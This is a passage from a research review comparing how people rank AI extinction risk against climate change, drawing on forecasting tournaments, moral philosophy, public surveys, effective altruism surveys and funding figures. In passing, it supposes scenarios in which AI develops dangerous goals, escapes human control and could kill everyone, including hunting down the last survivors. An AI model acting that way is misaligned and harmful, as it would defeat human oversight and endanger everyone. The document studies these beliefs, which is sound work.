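Researchers who disagree about extinction from climate change also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some, like Halstead, try to trace a specific causal chain from warming to extinction. They ask how far warming would cut harvests, how much hunger would add to civil conflict, and how often such conflicts draw in great powers. If each link is weak, the chance of extinction is tiny.

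Others, including Kemp and his colleagues in "Climate Endgame", treat climate change as a stress on connected systems. They doubt that anyone can list the important paths in advance, so they study how vulnerable societies are and how failures spread, as well as how hot the planet will get.

The two approaches put the burden of proof on different claims. A researcher who traces paths wants to see a plausible mechanism before raising the estimate. A researcher who thinks in systems considers "climate change won't contribute to extinction" a bold claim about a world nobody fully understands, so it needs more support than the claim that it might. Such a researcher can consider a climate catastrophe unlikely and still think that putting the odds at 1 in 100,000 is far too confident.

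The two sides read economic models differently for the same reason. These models add up damage to farming, health and work, and usually imply that people in 2100 will be richer than people today despite the warming. Path-tracers take this as evidence against collapse. Their opponents answer that the models work best in conditions close to today's and may fail in the extreme cases that matter.

Critics also object that if the world were as fragile as the systems approach implies, the droughts and heatwaves of poorer decades should have set off a global collapse. One answer is that the world economy has been tightly connected for only a few decades. If the chance of such a collapse were 5% a century, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would be 98%, so the absence of a collapse in that time is very weak evidence against the estimate. But this also makes the estimate hard to test,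 because even a researcher's whole career without a collapse would not count for much against it.

AI and engineered diseases could also strain connected systems, so the systems approach might raise the estimates for them as well as for climate change. Even if the approach is right, then, climate change wouldn't necessarily move up the ranking.

### A shared way of judging evidence?

Researchers who take the systems approach to climate change rely on incomplete theory and imperfect analogies, much as the concerned group does for AI. Halstead's demand for a specific mechanism is closer to the AI sceptics' reasoning. So whether people put climate change or AI first doesn't neatly match whether they trust the historical record or theory.

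Someone can also demand a detailed mechanism from climate researchers while accepting speculative forecasts about AI, which critics of the existential risk community see as a double standard. A defender could reply that an AI might hunt down the last survivors, which a warmer climate would not do. That difference is real, but it supports the defender's case only if one already accepts that an AI might want to kill everyone.

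A person who trusts evidence of observed harm and counts damage short of extinction could still have good reason to put climate change first. One of the sceptics Trötzmüller interviewed reasoned partly this way, but a single interview can't show how common this reasoning is.

The idea that people judge evidence the same way across debates is still only a conjecture. The institute wants to find out whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrust them on other topics. A direct test would be to give the same people two equally long and speculative arguments, one about AI and one about climate change, and ask how convincing each is. If a general distrust of theory explains which risk people put first, those who reject the AI argument should tend to reject the climate one too.

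### The record of AI forecasts

The institute's 2022 tournament suggests that sceptics, or at least superforecasters, are worse than experts at forecasting AI progress. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics have a better way of judging the future. Superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. AI reached that level in 2025. Superforecasters also gave only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that later came true, according to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary summary of the institute's 2025 follow-up.

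Forecasters haven't always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a later survey that asked them to predict AI's scores at the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

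The superforecasters' errors are evidence against the assumption that AI will change slowly, and so against any low estimate of extinction risk that depends on that assumption. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because advanced AI would take time to arrive. If it is arriving sooner than he expected, he should be more worried.

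But fast progress makes only one of the sceptics' steps more likely. Suppose one of the five steps in the invented example, each with a 25% chance, is the arrival of very powerful AI this century. If that becomes certain, the risk of extinction rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about the other four steps, which might be that AI develops dangerous goals, that people lose control of it, that they fail to respond in time, and that it can kill everyone.

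The adversarial collaboration's forecasts suggest that even a famous proof by AI would do little to settle the disagreement. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would solve either the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics thought this more likely, with a median of 20% against the concerned group's 10%. But in both groups, the median estimate of existential risk would barely change if this happened.

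People can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Ten of the 22 participants said that a year of global economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make them more worried about an existential catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said neither. Such growth might show that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it.

Experts on the institute's 2026 panel thought an AI catastrophe five times as likely if AI progress is rapid. But in the earlier tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions will have answers by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much more we should then trust the better forecasters' predictions about 2100.

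## Do the two sides hold different values?

People who agreed on every forecast could still rank the two dangers differently if they disagreed about how bad each outcome would be. They might disagree about whether extinction is far worse than a disaster with survivors, and whether people who may never be born matter morally. They might also disagree about whether a small chance of extinction outweighs harm that is almost certain, or whether people already harmed by other countries' emissions have a claim to be helped first.

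Suppose everyone accepts the same invented figures. AI has a 0.5% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. Climate change will certainly kill 40 million and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. For each of five moral views, the table shows each loss multiplied by its probability.

| Moral view | Weight of AI | Weight of climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Every death counts the same | 41 million | 40 million |
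| Deaths in an extinction count ten times as much | 410 million | 41 million |
| The 100 trillion people who might live later also count | 500 billion | 1 billion |
| A merely possible death counts half as much as a certain one | 20.5 million | 40 million |
| Deaths that other people's emissions cause count double | 41 million | 80 million |

The multipliers of ten and two are arbitrary, and smaller ones would make less difference. But if future people count at full value, the 40 million deaths hardly matter, and the ranking depends almost entirely on which danger is more likely to cause extinction.

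### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks these from best to worst in that order. Parfit expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity might last for a very long time.

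Someone who counts only the immediate dead will disagree with Parfit, because today the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second would kill 82 million more than that. This disagreement affects which risk people put first, because most climate catastrophes that researchers consider plausible would leave many survivors, whereas the AI catastrophe that safety researchers fear most might leave none.

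Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of studies with 2,507 people. They replaced his wars with unspecified catastrophes that kill 80% and 100% of humanity. They asked participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. They classed people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants were randomly assigned a modified version of the question.

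| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children but doesn't kill them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| If humanity survives, it will have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and his co-authors think people concentrate on the victims, which makes 80% dying seem almost as bad as 100%, and that they neglect what comes afterwards. When the catastrophe affected zebras or only prevented births, there was less immediate human suffering to think about, and more people found extinction uniquely bad. (In the American sample, the effect of sterilisation was too small to be sure of.)

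Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who had made existential risk their main cause, through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. Of the 28 who saw the question without a prompt, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, roughly four times the share among the general public. This is the clearest sign of a difference in values in any of this research.

The study compared only 28 people with the public, and nobody seems to have asked climate campaigners Parfit's question. The researchers also chose the 28 because they already prioritized existential risk, so we can't tell from the result whether their values led them to that priority or they absorbed Parfit's argument after joining the field.

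Part of the difference may come from what people expect of the future rather than from their values. In the last row of the table, the researchers promised a future free of war, crime and depression, without making any moral argument, and a large majority of ordinary people then agreed with Parfit. In a separate American sample, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to judge extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51). So two people could care equally about future generations and still disagree about how bad extinction would be, because they expect different lives for their descendants.

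People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and his co-authors suggest that more people might agree with Parfit after careful thought. That is possible, but half of the British sample still disagreed with him after a reminder that stated his main reason.

### People who may never exist

Almost everyone accepts that a hiker who finds broken glass on a trail should pick it up, and that it makes no difference whether someone would have stepped on it next week or in a hundred years. The case for counting future people starts from this judgment. If harm to future people matters as much as harm to people now, and vastly more people will live in the future than are alive today, then the future matters enormously. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", calculated that at least 10 million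 billion more people could live.

The broken glass example supports only part of the argument, because it is about a person who will exist and get hurt. Extinction would mean that later people never exist, and many philosophers doubt that this harms anyone. They think we have much stronger reasons to make people happy than to create new happy people. On their view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to those who die, and the loss of later generations makes it little or no worse. The public seems unsure. When Schubert and his co-authors asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was near the middle of the scale.

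Émile Torres thinks that counting people who might exist in the future leads to monstrous conclusions. In a 2021 essay for Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who calculate that if 100 trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines them facing two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that cuts the extinction risk by that amount. Torres says their own reasoning would force them to choose by flipping a coin.

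Torres then argues that warming could kill a great many people without ending humanity, and that a longtermist who compares those deaths with trillions of future lives will find them negligible. Bostrom had already written that the worst disasters in history, which for Torres include both world wars, were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres fears that wealthy people find this view attractive because it excuses them from worrying about climate victims and lets them feel morally superior for it.

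The button example is a powerful objection to strong longtermism. Supporters of that view have to explain why the living million don't come first. One answer is that nobody can measure a change of a millionth of a percentage point, so the second button doesn't exist. But that answer also weakens longtermists' calculations, which often rely on small changes in risk.

Torres's critique can explain the ranking only for people who put AI first because of future generations. By several published estimates, AI also comes first when only people alive today are counted, so a person can reach that ranking without appealing to future generations. Torres also quotes prominent longtermist writers, whose most startling sentences may not reflect how the average person working on AI risk thinks about a flood in Bangladesh.

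### A longtermist case for climate change

Some longtermists think longtermism gives them strong reasons to work on climate change. The forum essay *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously*, posted under the name Nir, gives three reasons.

Runaway warming, in which heat releases greenhouse gases that cause more heat, is unlikely but could make most of the planet uninhabitable. Longtermists already take small chances of total disaster from AI seriously, so they should do the same with runaway warming.

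Ordinary warming could also lead to extinction indirectly. Nir's main example is South Asia, where temperatures in parts of Rajasthan have reached 51°C and where India, Pakistan and China have nuclear weapons. Mass migration or a dispute over river water could start a war there. Nir adds that countries struggling with disasters would be less able to deal with other risks, such as biological weapons, and that countries angry about who caused the warming might refuse to cooperate on those risks.

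The third reason is about quality of life. A virus does most of its harm within a generation, but a hotter climate could make life worse for a very long time. Nir thinks even a longtermist who values new happy lives should give this lasting harm extra weight. Philosophers haven't settled whether creating happy people is as important as improving the lives of people who will exist anyway, so a careful longtermist should give some weight to the view that it isn't. That view favours protecting the people who will exist anyway.

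The third reason adds more the longer the harm lasts. Suppose humanity survives for another million years at its present size, and climate change makes every life 1% worse for the next 1,000 years. The loss is one hundred-thousandth of the value of that future, the same as from a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. If the harm lasts 100,000 years, the loss is a hundred times greater, equal to that from a 1 in 1,000 chance. These two chances match Halstead's and Ord's figures for the risk from climate change, so lasting harm from climate change could matter as much to a longtermist as the risk that it causes extinction.

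Readers of the essay objected that almost any problem makes governments less able to handle other risks. One said that a communist could say the same about the failure to have a revolution. Another expected the harm to last much less than 1,000 years in a future that might last billions, and thought people would intervene in the climate before it threatened their survival.

In his reply to one of them, Nir agreed that work on AI safety and engineered diseases tends to be much more urgent from a longtermist perspective. He claims only that some climate projects, such as research on how warming might lead to war, could do more good than some AI projects. So longtermists don't have to dismiss climate change, but Nir's case for working on it still treats AI safety as generally more urgent.

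### Certain harm and small chances

According to expected value theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is better than saving one person for certain. Many people who put AI first apply the same reasoning to extinction. They think a 1% chance of losing everyone is obviously worse than losing a few million people for certain.

One good reason to resist this is that forecasters are worst at estimating small probabilities. Another is that a rule that always multiplies probability by the size of the loss lets a large enough imagined loss outrank any real one. A donor who pays for flood defences can be fairly confident that they will protect someone, while one who pays for AI safety research may achieve nothing, because the danger was never real or because the research didn't help.

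Disliking risk can favour either side, though. People who want to be sure their money makes a difference will lean towards the climate, while those who want above all to avoid the worst possible outcome will lean towards AI, and may want to spend even more on preventing extinction than expected value theory recommends.

In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) tested how people weigh certainty against the number of lives saved. In the first of six studies, 246 Americans chose repeatedly between saving one living person for certain and possibly saving ten people living 100 to 100,000 years from now. The chance of saving the ten varied from 0% to 100%. If all lives count equally, the two options are equally good at 10%. Participants demanded more certainty the further in the future the ten people lived. In later studies, people also tolerated more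 uncertainty when the lives at stake were in the present.

These choices were hypothetical, and neither option mentioned AI or the climate. They suggest why a distant, speculative danger might get less support than one that is already doing harm. But the uncertainty in the experiment was about whether help would work, which is partly a factual question. Karim, in the earlier example, gave to climate work because he doubted that his money would make AI safer. A survey might record that as a preference for the present, but he would switch if someone convinced him that AI safety research worked.

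### Justice

Torres also objects to the way longtermists compare lives. The richest people have done far more than their share of the climate damage and will suffer least from it, while the people of the Maldives may lose their country and 18 million people in Bangladesh may lose their homes by 2050. Torres quotes a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw grants to longtermist research. Beckstead thought it plausible that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer workers produce and innovate more. Torres replies that many poor countries are poor partly because of colonialism and exploitation.

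The best argument for putting justice first is that people owe help to those they harm. A driver who knocks down a cyclist has to pay for the cyclist's care, even if the same money would save two strangers elsewhere. If rich countries are in the driver's position, they owe help to the people their emissions harm, even if they could help billions of future people instead. That would be a reason to put climate change first however large the risk from AI is.

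The compensation argument works better for governments than for individual donors. A country may owe compensation for its emissions, but that doesn't settle where a nurse in Leeds should donate £100. The argument can also apply to AI. If AI companies are taking even a small risk with everyone's life, they are imposing it on billions of people who never agreed to it and may get little of the profit.

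Researchers don't seem to have asked people on both sides how much weight they give to justice. The closest evidence comes from surveys of the American public, and it doesn't fit the view that longtermists are indifferent to today's victims.

### Whether priorities follow from probabilities

All of these arguments assume that people set their priorities by how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. Research on the public gives some reason to doubt that most people do this.

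For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct within 100 years. The median answer was 5%. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority, and the median answer was 30%. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the medians were 15% and 40%.

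The median American apparently wouldn't put extinction first unless its probability were at least 30%. On a simple count of lives, that is a very high threshold, equivalent to an expected loss of about 2.5 billion people. People may have set it so high because they thought most extinction risks were too hard to reduce, although 92% of the American sample thought humanity could reduce them at least slightly.

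The answers also contradict each other. In the same sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, yet 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they estimated to deserve that priority. At least a third must have given both answers. When a different group had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

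Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments.

In the first, half of 1,000 Americans began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. Thinking about the city made the scale of extinction more obvious, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who hadn't considered the city. But the two groups' priorities hardly differed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour other issues) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

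This is weaker evidence than it looks. The exercise reduced the share of people whose required likelihood was above their own estimate from 75% to 63%, so only about one person in eight crossed their own threshold. If each of them had moved up the priority scale by a full point, the average would have risen by about 0.12, and the observed difference was 0.10. Some people may well apply a threshold, but an experiment of this size couldn't detect it.

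In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by its consequences. They practised on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands, and 85% got at least two of the three practice questions right. The researchers then told them to use the method for the rest of the survey. The training did not affect the required likelihood (20%, compared with 22% without training) or people's priorities (an average of −0.69, compared with −0.68).

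Training did lower people's estimates of the chance of extinction, which the researchers hadn't expected. The median was 5% among trained participants and 12% among the others, so training left more people thinking the chance was below their own threshold.

Here, a group whose risk estimates were less than half as high had the same priorities. That is hard to explain if people set priorities by multiplying probability by loss. The training may have offset the effect of the lower estimates by also teaching people that unlikely risks can deserve priority when the stakes are high enough. Coleman and his co-authors suggest other explanations. Participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, they may already have been reasoning roughly this way, or their priorities may be relatively fixed.

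The last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the two experiments' results. People in the first leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, while people in the second leaned towards the other issues. The questions were similar, but the two control groups differed by more than a point, over ten times the effect of either intervention. Something about the sample or the questionnaire affected people's answers, so those answers can't have been completely fixed.

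These results mean that people might really disagree about the probabilities of harm from AI and climate change without that disagreement causing them to rank the two differently. Persuading a voter that AI is more dangerous than she thought might not change her priorities. The formula in Anna's example shows one way to reach a ranking, and it may fairly describe how forecasters and grant-makers who do the arithmetic for a living reach theirs, but there is little sign that most people use it.

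Coleman and his co-authors didn't study how people rank AI risk against climate change. They asked about extinction in general, mentioned AI only as one possible cause, and didn't include climate change among the issues they compared with extinction. They also acknowledge that they didn't look closely at how strongly people prefer to help those already suffering, a preference that might explain many of the answers.

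### Longtermists in the general public

Americans who are very concerned about the distant future worry more about climate change than other Americans do. We would expect the opposite if concern for the distant future made people rank climate change low.

The evidence comes mainly from the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, which psychologists developed to measure how much ordinary people agree with longtermist ideas. It has seven statements, such as "Positively influencing the long term future is a key moral priority of our time." In the later version, people rate their agreement from 0 to 100 for futures 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years away. The researchers class someone as a longtermist if their average rating is above 75 for the nearest future and doesn't fall for the later ones.

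In *The case for longtermism*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) used the scale in three surveys of nearly 800 Americans each, and 23% to 28% of respondents qualified as longtermists. In the first survey, longtermists worried more about global warming than other respondents did, expected it to harm the United States about ten years sooner, and gave more support to policies against it. The gaps between the two groups' averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.73 standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The gaps persisted after adjustment for age, gender, social status and political views.

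Longtermists also did more for the environment, but the gaps were smaller, at 0.34 for everyday behaviour and 0.17 for taking part in collective action.

In the third survey, on climate justice, longtermists gave more support to policies that would protect minority groups today, as well as future generations. In separate research, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that longtermists in the public also care more than other people about present generations, outsiders and nature. In these samples, people who care about the distant future are more likely than others to care about the victims Torres accuses longtermists of neglecting.

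The accusation is about a movement, though, and these participants were ordinary Americans who had agreed with some statements in an online survey. Law, Syropoulos and Young (2023) note in *Why Do Longtermists Care about Protecting the Environment?* that nobody knows whether committed members of the movement have the same broad sympathies.

Agreeing with the scale also requires much less than accepting the philosophy. None of its seven statements involves giving up anything in the present or compares future people with the victims of a flood, so they are easy to agree with. In an early survey, the average score was 6 out of 7. One statement combines reducing existential risks with promoting "sustainable development goals", so the scale already includes a little environmentalism. That probably accounts for some of the link with climate concern, though one statement in seven is unlikely to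 account for all of it.

A final experiment tested whether thinking about the distant future would change what people did. More than 2,000 participants did one of four exercises, such as imagining the broken glass on the trail or writing a letter from the year 2500, or did none. All four exercises made people feel more responsible for distant generations. Only the broken-glass exercise increased donations to a tree-planting charity, and the effect was small (d = 0.14). Since this was the only charity on offer, the experiment couldn't show whether people who did the exercises would rather have given to AI safety.

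### AI and climate change on the same scale

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) also asked about AI in three of the surveys they used to develop their scale. These surveys are the closest thing to a direct test of whether longtermist values favour AI over climate change. *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale* reports how strongly people's scores correlated with their concern about each danger.

| Survey | How people answered | AI | Climate change |
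|---|---|---|---|
| First (397 people) | Rated concern about each threat separately | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Second (402 people) | Ranked six threats by personal concern | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Third (903 people) | Rated concern about each threat separately | No positive link | Positive link |

In the first survey, people with more longtermist beliefs were slightly more concerned about both dangers. In the second, they ranked climate change higher and AI lower. A ranking can exaggerate this contrast, but the same survey also asked people to rate how likely each threat was to be the cause if humanity went extinct within a century, with no limit on how many threats they could rate highly. On that question, people with more longtermist beliefs gave climate change higher ratings (0.25), while their ratings for AI were not clearly different (−0.08). In the third survey, people with stronger longtermist beliefs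 were more concerned about every threat on the list except AI.

The correlations are weak, and even the strongest, 0.30, accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how people ranked climate change. Still, none of the three surveys suggests that caring about the distant future makes ordinary Americans put AI first, and two suggest that it goes with greater concern about climate change but not about AI. Among effective altruists, the correlation is reversed.

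A difference in beliefs could explain the reversal. Someone who cares about people 10,000 years from now will worry about whatever seems most likely to harm them. In the second survey, respondents thought climate change was much more likely than AI to cause extinction. Effective altruists have mostly heard the opposite. The same value would then lead the two groups to different priorities.

The published correlations can't confirm this, because they relate longtermist beliefs to one answer at a time. The longtermist argument for putting AI first depends on both concern for the distant future and a belief that AI is the more likely cause of extinction. The second survey covered both, so its data could show whether the few respondents who had both ranked AI first.

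## Do community, employer and funding shape the ranking?

Effective altruists have rated AI risk and climate change on the same scale in a series of surveys, so they are the best group for studying whether a community shapes the ranking. Those who are more involved in the movement tend to rate AI risk higher and climate change lower. Involvement may be changing their minds, or people who already prioritize AI risk may be getting more involved while others leave.

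### The Effective Altruism Survey

About 1,850 people answered the questions about causes in the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, run by Rethink Priorities. They rated each cause on a five-point scale from "no resources" to "top priority". About 70% made AI risk a top or near-top priority, level with global health and poverty. Only 35% rated climate change that highly, and 38% thought it should get no resources or only some. Ballan describes opinion on climate change as polarised in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* At least one respondent in twenty put both dangers at or near the top, since 70% and 35% add up to more than 100%.

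The movement hasn't always leaned this way. In 2015, global health and poverty clearly ranked first. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, slightly more respondents called climate change a top priority than said the same of AI risk. Ratings of most causes peaked in 2020. By 2024, the average rating for climate change had fallen to its lowest yet, while the rating for AI had risen steadily since 2015.

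Some of the rise in AI's rating reflects a change in who answered the survey. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey*, which covers the 2022 results, that the share of respondents who were highly engaged in the movement grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. But AI's rating also rose among less engaged respondents, so the change in the sample can't explain all of the increase.

The researchers used regression to estimate how closely each characteristic is linked to respondents' ratings of causes, holding the others constant. For 2024 they included age, year of joining, ethnicity, gender, student status and engagement. Engagement was by far the strongest predictor. Highly engaged people rated AI higher, and climate change and global health lower. Women and non-binary respondents rated climate change higher than men did, but Ballan calls such effects small compared with that of engagement.

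In 2022, less engaged and highly engaged respondents ranked causes in nearly opposite order. Less engaged respondents rated climate change above most other causes, though not above global poverty. Highly engaged respondents rated climate change especially low and gave AI risk the highest average rating of any cause.

Engagement is an awkward measure, however. The survey describes its top level as being heavily involved in the community, perhaps by helping to lead a group or working at an organisation aligned with the movement. Most climate jobs are outside such organisations, so someone who took a job in an energy ministry because of effective altruist ideas might report a lower level of engagement than a new recruit at an AI safety charity. A reader raised the same objection about people who work on global health. Moss replied that people who had pledged to give to charity also leaned towards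 longtermist causes, so the pattern doesn't depend only on where people work.

Involvement also leaves most of the variation unexplained. In 2019, members of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future as their most important cause, and people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to do so. Yet Rethink Priorities' models, which combined many such characteristics, accounted for only 2% to 15% of the variation in priorities. We would expect a closer fit if members simply adopted the movement's ranking. These comparisons are all between people inside the movement, so they can't show how much joining changes people's priorities.

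People who gave AI a high priority were also more likely to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Among all respondents in 2022, 46% rejected it and 23% accepted it. This attitude may have contributed to the ranking, because mainstream scientists have warned about climate change for decades, while AI risk had no comparable backing for most of the movement's history. Anyone who waited for established experts would have been slow to put AI first. However, people who reject mainstream experts may still defer to someone else, such as a respected blogger, rather than form their own view.

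### What longtermism predicts

In the 2022 and 2024 surveys, effective altruists who agreed with longtermism, the view that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, tended to rate AI higher and climate change lower than other respondents did. Among the general public, however, Syropoulos and colleagues found that people with longtermist beliefs worry more about the climate than others do.

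Differences in the questions may account for part of this. Effective altruists had to say whether the long-term future is *the most important* consideration, which is close to strong longtermism. In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. The public scale is milder. On climate, members of the public said how worried they were, while effective altruists in the 2022 survey rated how much "EAs" should prioritise each cause. An effective altruist can be very worried about climate change and still give it a low priority because so many other people are working on it.

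The public scale may also measure general kindness. People who qualify as longtermists on it are more altruistic towards strangers, according to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*. Altruism varies widely among the general public, and that variation alone could link the scale to climate concern. Nearly everyone who joins effective altruism wants to help strangers, so whether they agree with a statement about the far future depends mostly on their theory of how to help.

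The two groups may see climate change as different kinds of cause. Syropoulos and colleagues cite support for pro-environmental policies as an example of longtermist behaviour. Within the movement, people who support climate work also tend to support causes that help people now. But when respondents to the 2019 survey had to choose one broad cause, 46% of those who had called climate change a top priority chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Many of the movement's climate supporters apparently see themselves as working for the long term too.

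People might also rank the two risks differently because they disagree about which is more likely to cause extinction or about where extra effort would achieve more.

The 2022 data offer some support for this. Agreement with the statement about the long-term future correlated at 0.46 with prioritizing risks such as AI and pandemics over poverty and mental health. Comfort with "low-probability, high-impact interventions" predicted that preference about equally well. Moss suspects the split between the two sets of causes has more to do with how people judge evidence than with how much they care about the future. Elsey and Moss's comparison left out climate change, so it is only indirect evidence about how people rank climate change against AI risk.

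A reader of the 2024 results asked why AI risk should count as a longtermist cause, since many people expect the danger within ten years. The researchers answered that people who rated AI highly wanted to give almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist work. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the category was labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone who feared only for her own children would also have put money for AI safety there. The researchers had stronger evidence in their other finding, that people who agreed with the explicit statement about the long-term future also gave AI a higher priority.

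To find out why the correlation reverses, researchers could ask both groups both sets of questions. If effective altruists who score high on the public scale worry more about climate change than other effective altruists do, but still want the movement to spend less on it, the reversal would come mostly from how researchers measure priority. If they worry less and also want less spending, a difference in beliefs about the danger would be the more likely cause.

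### Neglectedness in dollars

Effective altruists constantly hear the argument from neglectedness, but other people seldom do. The argument depends on how much money each field already has.

Nobody knows exactly how much funding AI safety receives. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated it at about $9 million in 2017, and it is much larger now. According to the digest *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of that year to $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to donate $20–40 million. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, but the bulletin couldn't establish how much of that went to AI safety because some grants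 aren't public.

If AI safety now gets $1 billion a year, to use a round number, the $1.265 trillion in annual climate finance that 80,000 Hours cited is 1,265 times as much.

If the two problems are equally solvable, as 80,000 Hours defines the term, a donor who thought climate change was a thousand times bigger would still do more good by funding work on AI risk.

That conclusion is hard to believe, partly because the figure for climate finance includes investments such as solar farms and electric cars, which people make to earn a return. A donor might instead want to fund research on extreme warming. If only 1% of climate finance resembles what a donor would support, the relevant sum is about $12.7 billion. The figure for AI may also be too low, because it leaves out what AI companies spend on safety. The table shows how many times bigger climate change would have to be for the next dollar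 to do as much good there as in AI safety.

| Climate money that counts | AI safety gets $1 billion | AI safety gets $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All $1.265 trillion | 1,265 times | 127 times |
| 1% of it | 13 times | 1.3 times |

In the bottom right corner, neglectedness hardly favours AI, and that case may be plausible. Chuzeville (2026) writes in *AI safety philanthropic capital* that "AI safety may be heading for a funding shock." Chuzeville starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support spending of $37–100 billion a year on a broad range of causes. Much less would reach AI safety in the strict sense, because donors can't sell all their assets at once, don't pay out everything they have, and care about other causes too.

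A large inflow of money would also test whether effective altruists put AI first mainly because it is neglected. If so, they should rate it lower as the money arrives, as 80,000 Hours did with climate change. If their ratings don't change, neglectedness was probably not the main reason.

Like Anna with her donation, people can consider climate change the larger problem and still choose a career in AI safety. A civil engineer might believe that climate change matters five times as much as AI risk, and have two jobs to choose from. One is on flood defences, for which dozens of people nearly as good as her have applied. The other is at an AI safety institute that has searched for a year for someone who understands safety standards. If she takes the AI job because the flood defences will go ahead without her, anyone who infers her ranking from her employer will wrongly conclude that she puts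 AI risk first.

### Funders and dissent

Some critics think the institutions around AI risk explain its high ranking better than the arguments do. Cremer and Kemp make this case most fully in *Democratising Risk* (2021), which they wrote while working at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines strong longtermism with transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond human biology, and total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being. On this view, never reaching an advanced technological future would itself be an existential catastrophe, and AI is both central to that future and a threat to it.

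Cremer and Kemp think this outlook, together with crude risk assessment, makes climate change rank lower. Researchers have extensive evidence about warming, which limits the scenarios they can propose. Nobody has built the kind of AI that might kill everyone, so scenarios in which it does are much harder to rule out. Researchers looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone will therefore favour the one they know least about, and Cremer and Kemp warn that their field "will end up writing science fiction". They prefer the systems approach that Kemp later took in "Climate Endgame".

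Cremer and Kemp point out that Toby Ord, who gave AI the highest odds of any risk in *The Precipice*, called the case for AI risk the most speculative in the book. But they don't dwell on the fact that a lack of evidence makes an estimate unreliable in both directions, so it is no reason by itself to think that AI is less dangerous than climate change.

Critics also question who funds and staffs the field. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the money comes from technology fortunes. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, compared with $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics. Cremer and Kemp want a more varied field, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to help decide which risks to take. These changes might move climate change up the ranking, since the public put it first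 in AXA's international survey, but respondents also put AI second.

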